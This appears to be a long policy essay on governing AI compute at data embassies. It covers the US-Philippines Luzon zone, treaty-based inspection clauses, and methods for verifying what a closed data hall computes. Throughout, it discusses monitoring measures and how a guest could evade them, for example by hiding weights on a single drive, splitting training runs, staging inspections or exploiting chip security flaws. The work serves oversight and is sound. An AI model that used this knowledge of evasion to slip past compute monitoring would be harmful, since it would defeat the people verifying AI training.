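On 16 April 2026 the US State Department announced plans for a 4,000-acre "Economic Security Zone" on the Philippine island of Luzon. It would be the first industrial hub of Pax Silica, an American-led effort to move supply chains for AI and chips away from China. The two governments would set up "joint governance frameworks", and the United States would contribute expertise in contracts, regulation and dispute resolution, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines, US to build 1,619-hectare 'economic security zone' in Luzon* (2026).

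Beltran wrote in *Can a US-governed ‘Pax Silica’ hub turn Philippines into a chip powerhouse?* that the zone would reportedly operate under US common law, and other press reports said that American staff would have diplomatic immunity. In May, Joshua Bingcang, who heads the Philippine agency that manages the land, denied this. "That's their request but we did not agree to that," he said, as quoted in The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. He called the arrangement a "normal commercial agreement". Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, disputed the reports as taken out of context.

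By August, the known terms looked much like those of an ordinary special economic zone. Munoz (2026), in *Operationalizing Pax Silica as the Economic Anchor of the US-Philippine Alliance*, reports that the zone would have neither extraterritoriality nor diplomatic immunity, and that Philippine law and courts would apply. The first two years are rent-free while the parties plan, and Philippine law now allows foreign investors to lease land for up to 99 years.

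Those terms are not final. President Trump visited Manila in November without signing anything on the zone, and Philippine trade officials still hope for a legal framework by the end of the year. Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, reports protests in several cities and a demand that the government publish the draft. Officials will not be able to tell whether the text restores immunity under another name until they can read its clauses on entry, courts and disputes.

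Manila probably refused immunity partly because of the site's history. Clark, where the site lies, was once an American military base, and in 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept American bases in the country. Munoz adds a more practical reason, that keeping the project within existing law avoids any need for Congress to act. Other governments that need their legislature's approval to grant immunity would also have a good excuse to refuse it.

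Helberg told reporters that the investments would need to "outlive administrations in both of our countries". The developers of Próspera also wanted their investment to outlast changes of government. A long lease with international arbitration could give investors much of that security without any immunity. The Philippines could then keep the right to inspect a data hall but face a large claim if it shut one down.

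The zone could eventually hold a great deal of compute. Munoz puts its expected power need at 5,000 MW, more than a third of Luzon's peak demand. Most of that capacity is unbuilt, and it is intended for factories as well as data centres. A tenth of it could run enough GB200 racks to do more than 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. The planners aim to break ground before the end of 2028, so the Philippines has time to decide what it wants to know about training there.

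Manila turned down immunity about a month after the announcement. Honduras has spent more than four years trying to undo what it granted.

### What carries over to chips and weights

| Case | What it needed from outside | How long an answer took | Does an AI site have the same weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HavenCo | Network links and Britain's tolerance | About two years, mostly through business failure | Partly; it needs chips and power, but recognised states protect it |
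| Flags of convenience | Access to foreign ports | About 60 years | Only if someone offers the model for sale abroad |
| Offshore banking | Dollar payments | 75 years to the UBS settlement, then eight to automatic exchange | Partly; it needs new chips but can go on using old ones |
| Próspera | Foreign investment and the host's promises | More than four years since repeal, with no final answer | Yes, if its privileges come from the host's own law |
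| Luzon zone | Philippine consent, land and power | About a month to refuse immunity | Yes, until the host consents |

Overseers of AI compute have an advantage that shipping and banking regulators never had, because advanced AI chips come from a handful of suppliers, while almost anyone with money can buy a ship or open a small bank. A large cluster is also expensive, heavy and difficult to move. If the main suppliers refused to sell to sites that admit no inspectors, a host would struggle to replace those suppliers, though it could turn to less efficient Chinese chips.

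Model weights are harder to oversee than anything in the older cases because copies can be in twenty places at once. Port inspectors can hold a ship, and a bank can freeze an account, because the ship or the balance is in one place at a time. The right to enter any one data centre is less useful when there are copies of the weights elsewhere.

The older remedies also worked because the same customers kept coming back. A shipowner who avoids inspection this month will need a port again next month, so the authorities can improve their methods over decades. An AI developer may need only one successful run, so the slow development of oversight in shipping and banking is more worrying than reassuring, even though both ended up with working systems of inspection and reporting.

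### Will hosts compete by lowering standards?

Many people expect data embassies to set off a "race to the bottom". Suppose two countries want the same AI data centre. A requirement to declare and test large training runs would delay the developer and might reveal its secrets. If one country drops the requirement, it gets the jobs, the rent and perhaps some computing power for its ministries, while any harm from an untested model would fall mostly on the rest of the world. The other country then drops its requirement too. Both end up with weaker rules than they would have chosen together, and neither can tighten them alone without risking the loss of the data centre.

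The history of tax supports this argument. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% by the early 2020s, partly because countries competed for mobile investment. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in principle on a minimum rate of 15% for large multinationals, and few would have wanted one if competition had been harmless. Flags of convenience also fit the argument, at least until port inspections became effective.

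After the financial crisis of 2008, large economies pressured tax havens into signing tax treaties. The economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman reported in 2014 that the treaties brought little money back to evaders' home countries, and that some evaders moved their deposits to havens that had no treaty with their own country. Developers could similarly move model weights to a well-connected host if one stayed outside an agreement.

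Saudi Arabia's draft hub law and licence-free US chip exports to the United Arab Emirates suggest that such competition over AI has already begun. But most of the countries bidding for data centres have few binding rules on frontier AI, so a race would mainly consist of governments putting off rules they might otherwise have adopted, which would be hard to see.

There is also substantial evidence on the other side. The United States kept negotiating after the Philippines refused to grant immunity, which suggests that a host with something to offer does not have to accept every demand. HavenCo dropped more rules than any government has, and it struggled to find customers. Investors in AI infrastructure also tend to want reliable courts, steady electricity and protection from seizure, and a state that will waive any rule for one company may change the rules on that company later.

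Large markets can even raise standards. The political scientist David Vogel named this the "California effect", after the state's strict limits on car emissions. Manufacturers met the limits because they wanted to sell cars there, and other states then adopted them. The White List works similarly for shipping registers. A data embassy could also benefit from accepting inspection if customers or chip suppliers preferred sites that did so.

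That upward pull depends on the customer wanting access to a strict market. It should work fairly well on a company that sells its models in Europe, but hardly at all on a guest government that trains a model for its security services.

Competition between hosts is most dangerous for small sites and stored copies, where one permissive country could undo the caution of all the others. Almost any country could host a 2 MW hall, and a single drive of stolen weights needs no special host. Only a limited number of countries can offer several hundred megawatts and get the chips to use them, so the main suppliers and a handful of hosts could agree on common terms for the largest sites.

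## Writing inspection rights into a hosting agreement

Armies keep weapons and bases abroad, so arms control treaties already include rules for inspecting one country's facilities on another country's soil. These rules cover inspections for chemical weapons, missiles and nuclear material. No international body inspects AI training yet, so a host and a guest that want inspections must write their own terms, but they can adapt much of the wording from these treaties.

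### Chemical weapons: the guest answers and the host helps

Most of the inspection rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, are in an annex that binds the parties as fully as the main articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Part I, paragraph 8 of the convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines the "Host State" as "the State on whose territory lie facilities or areas of another State", provided that the other state is a party and the facilities are open to inspection. Under paragraph 12, the "Inspected State Party" includes a state whose facility is abroad. If the convention covered AI chips, Estonia would be the inspected state for its data hall in Luxembourg.

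Part II of the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex divides the duties between the two governments, including where one of them has not joined.

| | Host has joined | Host has not joined |
|---|---|---|
| Guest has joined | The guest must fulfil the inspection duties, and the host must help inspectors reach the site and do their work (paragraph 19) | The guest must take "all necessary measures" to get inspectors in, including getting the host to accept them (paragraph 20) |
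| Guest has not joined | The host must take all necessary measures to get inspectors in (paragraph 21) | Neither has a duty |

A state that cannot secure access under paragraph 20 or 21 must show that it took all necessary measures. A host that had voluntarily promised a guest never to let anyone in would struggle to show this.

Article IX, paragraph 8 of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site on another party's territory or in any other place under that party's "jurisdiction or control". Control means practical command of a place, so this wording suits a data embassy, where the host may keep legal authority over a data hall while the guest decides who enters. With this wording, the guest cannot avoid inspection by pointing out that the hall is on someone else's territory.

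The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection hard to block. Under Article IX, paragraph 17, the organisation's Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly irrelevant, and three-quarters of all its members must vote to do so. The state requesting the inspection and the state to be inspected cannot vote. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice, and Part X, paragraph 39 of the convention's annex gives it up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Together, these periods may give it five days to prepare.

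Inside, the inspectors get "managed access", meaning they negotiate what they may see so that the state can protect unrelated secrets. The state may cover equipment, log off computers or limit inspectors to a sample of rooms they choose (paragraph 48). In return, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion by other means (paragraph 42).

These rules would need changes for AI. Inspectors looking for a training run would lose most of their evidence if the computers were off, which matters little in a search for nerve agent. Paragraphs 29 and 30 let inspectors check vehicles leaving the site but not people, who could carry out a model on a pocket-sized drive. Five days' warning is tolerable for catching a 90-day training run but far too long for stopping someone from copying the weights.

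The convention's 193 parties have destroyed all their declared stockpiles under verification (Guarguaglini, *What are the initiatives of OPCW to free the world*). Challenge inspections contributed nothing directly to that record. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) called them "uncharted territory", and no state appears to have requested one since. In July 2025 the OPCW, which runs the inspections, was still reporting on its readiness to conduct one (OPCW, 2025).

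Other states had ample reason to request a challenge inspection of Syria. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a weapons programme, but the OPCW's investigations later showed that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Other members tried for years to bring it into compliance but made no progress until its new government promised full cooperation in 2025. To request a challenge inspection, a government must publicly accuse another, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. A hosting agreement should therefore provide for routine visits that nobody has to justify, and keep challenge inspections as a backup.

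### Missiles: Soviet inspectors at American bases

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Many of the American missiles were in Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. These countries were not parties to the treaty, but inspectors needed their consent to enter, as Richter explains in *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

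The five countries gave that consent three days after the superpowers signed. The agreement, which the US Department of Defense publishes as *Agreement Among the United States of America and the Kingdom of Belgium*, allows the inspections in Article I(1). Article I(5)(a) keeps the United States "fully responsible towards the Soviet Union" for its facilities in the five countries, and Article I(4) limits the hosts' duties to those they had expressly accepted.

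Under Article V, a host had 90 minutes to approve the inspectors' flight and had to help them reach a site within nine hours of the Soviet side naming it. In return, the host could object to inspectors with criminal records, examine their equipment and ask for a briefing afterwards. Article VI(7) also barred the United States from changing the inspection rules in ways that affected the hosts unless they expressly agreed.

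The Soviet Union was not a party to this agreement, so it exchanged separate notes with each of the five hosts. The United States did the same with East Germany and Czechoslovakia, where Soviet missiles were based, according to the White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988).

The inspections worked. Soviet teams began inspecting two bases in West Germany on 4 July 1988, and by May 1991 the superpowers had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Richter also writes that the inspections burdened the hosts considerably, because they had to create new units in their armed forces and ministries and keep staff available around the clock.

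Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could look inside a covered space only if it was large enough to hold a banned item. A host could adapt that size rule for racks of chips, but not for model weights. The inspections also had an end date, and stopped in May 2001. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* records that the United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would leave the treaty, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. By then, there had been no inspections for almost 18 years. In a hosting agreement, inspection rights should last as long as the chips are there.

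### Nuclear material under a state's control anywhere

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check that nuclear material is not used in bombs. The first two paragraphs of the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*, apply safeguards to all of a state's civilian nuclear work, whether on its own soil, under its legal authority or "carried out under its control anywhere". A similar AI clause would cover a guest's training run abroad whether or not an embassy hall counts as the guest's territory.

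Under paragraph 19 of the IAEA text, the agency's board may report a state, ultimately to the UN Security Council, if the agency is "not able to verify" that the state has diverted no material. The board doesn't have to prove a diversion, which would be hard for any overseer of a closed site. Under paragraph 18, it can also demand urgent action while a legal dispute is pending.

Paragraph 14 is a less attractive template. It lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for permitted military uses, such as submarine reactors, without revealing classified details. A similar exception for AI could cover almost any frontier model, because most have military uses.

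Under paragraph 15 of an older set of safeguards rules, reproduced by the IAEA (2026), states that supply nuclear equipment to each other may ask the agency to administer safeguards on it, provided that all parties to the arrangement ask. If an AI inspectorate ever exists, a host, a guest and the chip supplier's government could add it to a two-party hosting agreement in the same way.

The IAEA checks nuclear material in dozens of countries every year, but it cannot force a country to admit its inspectors. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency reported the refusal to the Security Council, but North Korea still did not let inspectors into the sites.

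### Seven clauses for a data embassy agreement

The clauses below are in plain language, for lawyers to refine. A "large training run" is one that uses more compute than a threshold set in an annex. The parties can lower this threshold as training methods improve.

> **Declaration.** The guest shall state the site's purpose and list its AI chips before installing them and every year afterwards. It shall report a large training run 30 days before it starts, including any part of the run at other sites.

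Inspectors need a declaration to check, and the host needs one to notice when a records vault is being used for something else. The guest gives up some privacy about its purchases and plans, and may object that the declaration would help an attacker choose targets. The host can let only a few named officials see the declaration, or read it on the guest's premises without taking a copy, as paragraph 8 of the nuclear text allows for sensitive designs.

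> **Commercial work.** This agreement gives no immunity or inviolability to the training or running of a model for sale or for a private party, whoever owns the chips.

Without this clause, a company could obtain a state's protection by renting the state's racks. With it, the guest state loses rent, and perhaps a partner that wanted the protection. The guest state will fairly point out that ministries rely on contractors, but the clause does not affect a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry, because that work is for the state. If one cluster serves both the ministry and paying customers, the guest state should separate the two workloads or accept that the whole cluster is unprotected.

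> **Responsible state.** The guest state is responsible for all computing at the site, including work by its contractors. It shall keep staff who can read the logs and stop any job without the operator's help.

The chemical and missile agreements both hold a state responsible for its own facility. The guest has to pay for competent staff and accept blame for a company's conduct. If the guest objects that it cannot know everything its contractor does, the host can reply that the guest should write the same access rights into its agreement with the contractor.

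> **Advance consent.** The guest agrees now that inspectors from a jointly appointed panel may enter any room with AI chips within 24 hours of giving notice. They may visit four times a year without giving reasons, and at any time if they state a suspicion. They may count chips, read meters and examine logs, but may not open state records or copy weights.

Consent to inspections is easier to get before the site opens than during a dispute. But even careful inspectors learn things, and a guest may fear that some of them are spies. Both governments can therefore vet the panel of inspectors in advance. For challenge inspections, they can also copy Part X, paragraph 2 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, which excludes nationals of the accusing and inspected states from the team. Managed access should let the guest cover the racks that hold its registers, but not log off the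 AI cluster. The inspectors can also have diplomatic immunity, as chemical weapons inspectors do.

> **Logs.** The guest shall record which jobs ran on which chips, for how long and for whom. It shall keep the records for five years, with a sealed copy outside the site.

A training run may finish before anyone suspects it, so inspectors need records they can check afterwards. Storing these records costs little, but they can leak or be subject to a foreign subpoena. Developers will also object that logs reveal their methods, but the logs need not contain code or training data, and a sealed copy could require keys from both the guest and the panel to open.

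> **Refusal.** If the panel certifies that the guest has not admitted inspectors in time, the rooms with AI chips lose their inviolability until an inspection is complete. The host may enter those rooms, cut their power and seal them. It may not copy or remove anything, and rooms with state records remain inviolable.

The guest's refusal of an inspection is enough to trigger the host's right of entry, so the host doesn't have to prove what is happening inside the hall. This clause is the guest's biggest concession, because the guest loses its veto just when relations are at their worst. It may fear that the host will invent a refusal as a pretext for seizing the chips. The panel must therefore certify the refusal, and the guest should be able to go to an arbitrator within days, though without delaying entry. The agreement should also state that the hall is not part of the guest's diplomatic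 mission. Otherwise the guest could invoke the Vienna Convention, which has no exception for refused inspections.

> **Termination.** Protection for AI computing ends 30 days after either side gives notice. The guest shall list every model at the site and every copy elsewhere. Models from undeclared runs stay sealed until the panel has tested them or a tribunal has ruled.

A host that returns everything may be handing back a dangerous model that nobody has examined. If the host keeps the model for testing, the guest may lose the use of something it paid for until the tests end. Sealing preserves evidence but does little else, because, as the guest will point out, it could already have sent a copy home. If the guest gave a false list of copies, that would be a clear breach that the host could later prove. Article I(3) of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a precedent for responsibility that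 outlasts a state's presence, because it requires states to destroy chemical weapons they abandoned in other parties' territory.

All of these clauses except the one on commercial work apply to a government's own training runs as well as a company's. A national laboratory that trained a model for its country's security services could keep its immunity from lawsuits but would still have to declare the run and admit inspectors.

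### Amending the Estonia-Luxembourg agreement

Estonia's registers need very little AI hardware, so its agreement is a fairly easy one to amend. The two governments could cap the site's AI chips at a combined peak speed of 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at 8-bit precision. That allows 16 GB200 chips or four Vera Rubin chips. At 40% utilisation for a year, they could do

8 × 10¹⁶ × 0.4 × 31,536,000 ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP,

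which is a tenth of the EU's threshold. The 16 GB200 chips would have about 3 terabytes of memory. On the assumptions used earlier for a full rack, they could run a two-trillion-parameter model for about 400 people at once, so Estonia could still offer an assistant that answers questions about the registers.

The table shows the changes to the *Agreement between the Republic of Estonia and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg*.

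| Article | Amendment | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1, definitions | Protected data are the registers in an annex and other records that Estonian authorities hold for public functions. Protected equipment is what appears on a signed list, within the cap. | A company's model and unlisted chips fall outside the definitions |
| 2, functioning | Registers and AI chips must be in separate rooms with separate power | Luxembourg can shut down the chips without touching the registers |
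| 3, inviolability | Add advance consent and the consequences of refusal, for the AI room only | Luxembourg still may not enter the register room, except in an emergency |
| 5, immunity | Covers listed equipment only while Estonia uses it for the agreed purpose | Rented chips lose immunity |
| 6, archives and communications | Replace "all data" with protected data, exclude job logs, and limit free communication to official messages | Luxembourg can read the logs and order a model to stay on site |
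| 7, use | State the purpose, and ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, including a share of a larger run elsewhere | Estonia cannot split a run to stay below the limit |
| 8, disputes | A standing arbitrator can give interim orders within 72 hours | A party cannot delay by failing to appoint an arbitrator |
| 10, termination | Keep 24 months for registers; 30 days for AI computing; seal undeclared models | Estonia has time to move its records but not to finish a run |

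Suppose a developer persuades Estonia to install the 18 GB200 racks needed for a 90-day run at the EU threshold, which hold 1,296 chips, or 81 times the cap. If Estonia asks permission, Luxembourg can refuse. If Estonia installs them secretly and the hall's power use jumps, the panel can demand entry to the AI room and be inside the next day. If Estonia refuses entry, Luxembourg can switch off the AI room the same day, but the land register next door stays closed to Luxembourg's officers.

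The cap doesn't restrict stored weights. A stolen model would fit on one drive in the register room, where inspectors may not open the files. Inspectors might find it if they could search every drive, but that would destroy the confidentiality Estonia sought. I think the amended agreement should accept that gap, since anyone who wants to hide a single drive has many easier places to put it.

Under Article 9, amendments need written agreement and take effect 30 days after both countries confirm that they have met their constitutional requirements, which would probably mean another vote in Luxembourg's parliament. The equipment list could come sooner, because Article 1(d) already refers to agreement between the two competent authorities, so they could sign a list that includes the cap without an amendment. The list would give Luxembourg no right to enter, but it would make unlisted chips much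 harder to defend as protected equipment.

### Why two states cannot sign away a third state's rights

A treaty between two states cannot bind a third state or take away its rights without its consent. The INF negotiators followed this rule when they asked the five hosts for permission. Article IX, paragraph 2 of the chemical weapons treaty applies the same rule among the treaty's own members. It lets two members arrange inspections between themselves but provides that such arrangements "shall not affect the rights and obligations" of any member under other provisions.

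Suppose Estonia, Luxembourg and Finland all joined an AI treaty with challenge inspections, and Finland suspected a banned training run in Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. Estonia could not refuse an inspection on the ground that its agreement with Luxembourg keeps everyone out, because Finland never gave up its right to ask for one and the other two countries cannot give it up on Finland's behalf. Estonia and Luxembourg could still refuse to let inspectors in, but both would be breaking the AI treaty. To remove any doubt, a hosting agreement should include a sentence confirming that nothing in it limits an inspection under a treaty that either party has joined.

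The same rule protects a host that has not joined the treaty. If Luxembourg had not joined, Finland would have no treaty right against it, and inspectors could not enter Luxembourg's territory without its permission, even if Estonia wanted them to. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are still not parties to the chemical weapons treaty, so even a ban that almost every country has accepted leaves a few places where an uncooperative guest could build chemical weapons. A guest that wanted to keep AI compute away from inspectors might need only one host outside the treaty, provided that host had enough electricity.

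An AI treaty could reduce this problem by being stricter than the chemical weapons annex, which excuses a guest that tried everything and failed to get inspectors in (paragraph 20). It could forbid members to place large numbers of chips in a non-member country, or supply them to a site there, until that country had consented in writing to inspections. A non-member host could still refuse, but its guests and chips would then have to come from other non-members.

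A host might be willing to admit inspectors but not to join the treaty, perhaps because it does not want limits on its own AI projects. Belgium and the other four hosts were in a similar position in 1987. They stayed outside the INF Treaty and accepted none of its limits on missiles, but they let the inspectors in.

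## Verifying what a closed site is doing, and responding to refusal

A right to inspect a data hall is useful only if inspectors can tell what its computers have been doing. Suppose a guest state has a hall with 25 MW of computing equipment, enough for about 190 GB200 racks or nearly 14,000 chips, and says the hall runs software for its ministries. At 40% utilisation, it could do 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. A training run there could pass the EU's training-compute threshold in just over eight days and California's in 12 weeks.

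### What shows from outside

Sales records are the earliest evidence, because they exist before the chips arrive. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China, leaving 3.36 million with small or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to reduce the unexplained part to about a million chips, still enough for dozens of halls like this one. Tracing owners is cheap and works today, but it reveals little about where the chips are. Epoch AI had identified the buildings housing only 15% of them.

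The host can tell from the electricity meter how heavily the data hall is being used. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, while a data centre's load stays nearly flat. Experiments suggest that finer power readings can be used to distinguish training from serving users, but a monthly bill is not detailed enough for this.

Governments without access to the meter can use satellite images, which mainly reveal cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10 MW AI facility can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small have large cooling towers. At 1 MW the coolers look like those on a supermarket or hospital, and a 0.1 MW cluster fits in a shipping container. In one small test, an image classifier built by the researcher Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Finding a data centre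 on a map is harder than recognising one in a picture, which may be why Epoch AI has trouble below 100 MW. Since everyone involved knows where a data embassy is, images are most useful for showing that it has grown.

People are the other outside source of information. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement. Three depend on technology: security features in the chips, monitors on the network, and sensors that measure things like power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Large models take many people to develop. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the people who maintain the buildings.

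A whistleblower programme needs no new technology. It can offer rewards, anonymity and regular meetings with inspectors. Nobody knows how well it would work at a data embassy, where the staff may be a few carefully chosen civil servants of the guest state. AI is also reducing the number of engineers a run needs, which leaves fewer potential whistleblowers. The host can make reports more likely by offering protection and a residence permit to anyone who reports an undeclared run.

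### Finding the chips

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server at a known address sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in glass fibre, so a round trip of 10 ms puts the chip within

200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip may be much closer, because cables bend and equipment adds delay. A 1,000 km circle around a server in Luxembourg includes London and Berlin but not Tallinn. The check could therefore show that Estonia had not taken its chips home, but not that they were still in Luxembourg. Using several servers narrows the possible location to the area where their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and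 Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that the method would cost under $1 million for the chips' software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The method works only once the chips are on a network, so it would not work at a fully isolated site, which is what Luxembourg's parliamentary committee expected Estonia's data embassy to be.

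NVIDIA's location software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company first described it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require the software from "neoclouds" (companies that rent AI chips to others) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and that NVIDIA will also keep checking customers' sites in person. The company has not said when the requirement starts or what happens to a neocloud that refuses. The requirement would apparently not cover the hall in this example, because a ministry that owns its chips and rents them to nobody is not a neocloud.

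Congress may soon go further with the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would make the Commerce Department require some form of tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. By July lawmakers were moving it into the annual defence bill with two other export measures, which Beijing denounced as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval the sponsors needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The measure had not become law by 5 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

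The committee's text gives the department up to a year after enactment and a choice of methods, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in a forum post titled *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that a predictable visit leaves time to move things. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is sound, though the department could still choose to give short notice. The bill has a larger limitation for data embassies. It is meant to catch chips diverted to prohibited places, so a chip that never left its approved hall would pass regardless of what the guest did with it.

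Even a perfect location check would not show a chip's legal status, including whether the host's police may enter the building that houses it. Hosts therefore also need a register of protected sites. Each entry could identify the rooms, the guest, the agreement and its end date, the approved chips and power, and the person who can admit inspectors. Before shipping, a supplier could look up the delivery address and ask whether the guest had accepted inspections. Saudi Arabia's draft hub law already provides for a register of hubs, which could be a starting point.

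Guests may worry that attackers could read the register, just as they may worry about their own declarations. Limiting access to a few named officials would help in both cases. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

A register of chips would complement the register of sites. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the Bureau of Industry and Security list chips' serial numbers and owners, then pick chips at random for inspection. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each one to a nearby American embassy or trade office, which would check it and return it. This suits a closed site unusually well because inspectors would not need to enter. The supplier would have to make these inspections a condition of sale, since the host cannot requisition the guest's property. An inspection would show that the chip was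 in the country, but not what it had been computing.

### What inspectors could check inside

A visit is least intrusive before the data hall opens, because the guest has no secrets there yet. The International Atomic Energy Agency compares nuclear plants with their declared designs during construction to make sure they have no hidden rooms or pipes, and inspectors could do the same for a data hall.

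Once the hall is running, the guest may accept a video inspection more readily than a visit. An auditor in another building tells a member of staff where to point the camera, which rack to open and which serial number to show. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as less effective than visiting, but much cheaper. Either kind of inspection can establish that the hall has 190 racks, but not what they were used for last month.

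A sealed network monitor would address that. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, so they produce more traffic between them than chips that answer separate users. The monitor would record a random sample of this traffic, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared work should produce. Baker and colleagues warn that the strongest version has to record traffic between individual chips, which means redesigning the hardware around them, and that encrypted traffic is useless without the key. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that both sides could trust to record a cluster's traffic, but the device is so far only a schematic design.

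Electrical sensors are simpler. Chips draw current in different patterns for different workloads, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) explores this with measurements from one NVIDIA H200 chip during training, inference and other work. The hall has nearly 14,000 chips, so the method needs more development before it could be used there.

Inspectors can also use sensors to measure the hall's power use, estimate from that how much computing it did, subtract the declared jobs, and ask about the remainder. If the estimate is off by 5%, 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared computing could go unnoticed in a year, about twice the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues accept this, and recommend such methods where a small undeclared share would be tolerable. I doubt it would be tolerable at a site this size, unless inspectors had other evidence.

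Chips could also record their own work. A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software, which could make the chip sign a record of every job, naming the model, code and data. This would give the clearest view of any method, and limited versions exist. But it depends on the chip's own security. Intel reported that people found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its and AMD's security features of this type, and a hardware flaw usually lasts for the life of the chip.

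The remaining method is to repeat part of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes how a developer would save the weights at intervals during training and record which data it used in between. An inspector picks an interval, repeats the training from the saved weights with the same data, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. An exact match is not required because large computations seldom repeat exactly.

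Sampling makes this affordable. Suppose the guest declares a 12-day training run on the whole hall, and the inspectors divide it into 100,000 intervals of about ten seconds. If 5% of the intervals are false, the chance that 59 random checks catch at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 95%.

Repeating 59 intervals takes as much computing as one rack does in about a day and a half. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar system that checks fine-tuning by repeating small selected parts of it inside protected hardware. Mathematical proofs of training would give stronger guarantees, but *OVIG* (2026) finds that they still require heavy computation and are difficult to use routinely on large models.

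Re-running the declared work shows that it is real but doesn't rule out other work in the hall, so inspectors also need the bookkeeping. They should compare several checks, because a determined operator might defeat any single one. American prosecutors alleged this year that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had staged an inspection.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, including one from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Seven of the eight call for on-site inspectors, and the next table gives a possible reason.

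| Method | Whose cooperation it needs | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Suppliers and resellers | In use, with gaps |
| Chip registry and return requests | The supplier's government and the owners | Proposal |
| Electricity meter | The power company | In use for billing |
| Satellite images | Nobody's | In use; poor below 10 MW |
| Staff reports | The staff's | Possible now, effect unknown |
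| Location by signal delay | The chip maker and the operator | Prototype; NVIDIA sells chips that support location software |
| Video inspection | The guest's | Equipment exists |
| Sealed network monitor | The guest's | Design |
| Current sensors | The guest's | Laboratory measurements |
| Records signed by the chips | The guest's and the chip maker's | Limited versions, doubtful security |
| Re-running samples | The guest's | Research prototypes |

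An overseer can learn a lot about a site's size without the guest's help, but it needs the guest's permission or an informant to learn what the site is computing.

### Disputes over readiness and secrecy

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could track chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing. NVIDIA's own product is better evidence of whether tracking works than either statement, at least for rough location.

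Researchers have also become more optimistic about location checks. In a 2025 Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart thought these checks were highly feasible but two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald now include them among the methods governments could introduce in about a year.

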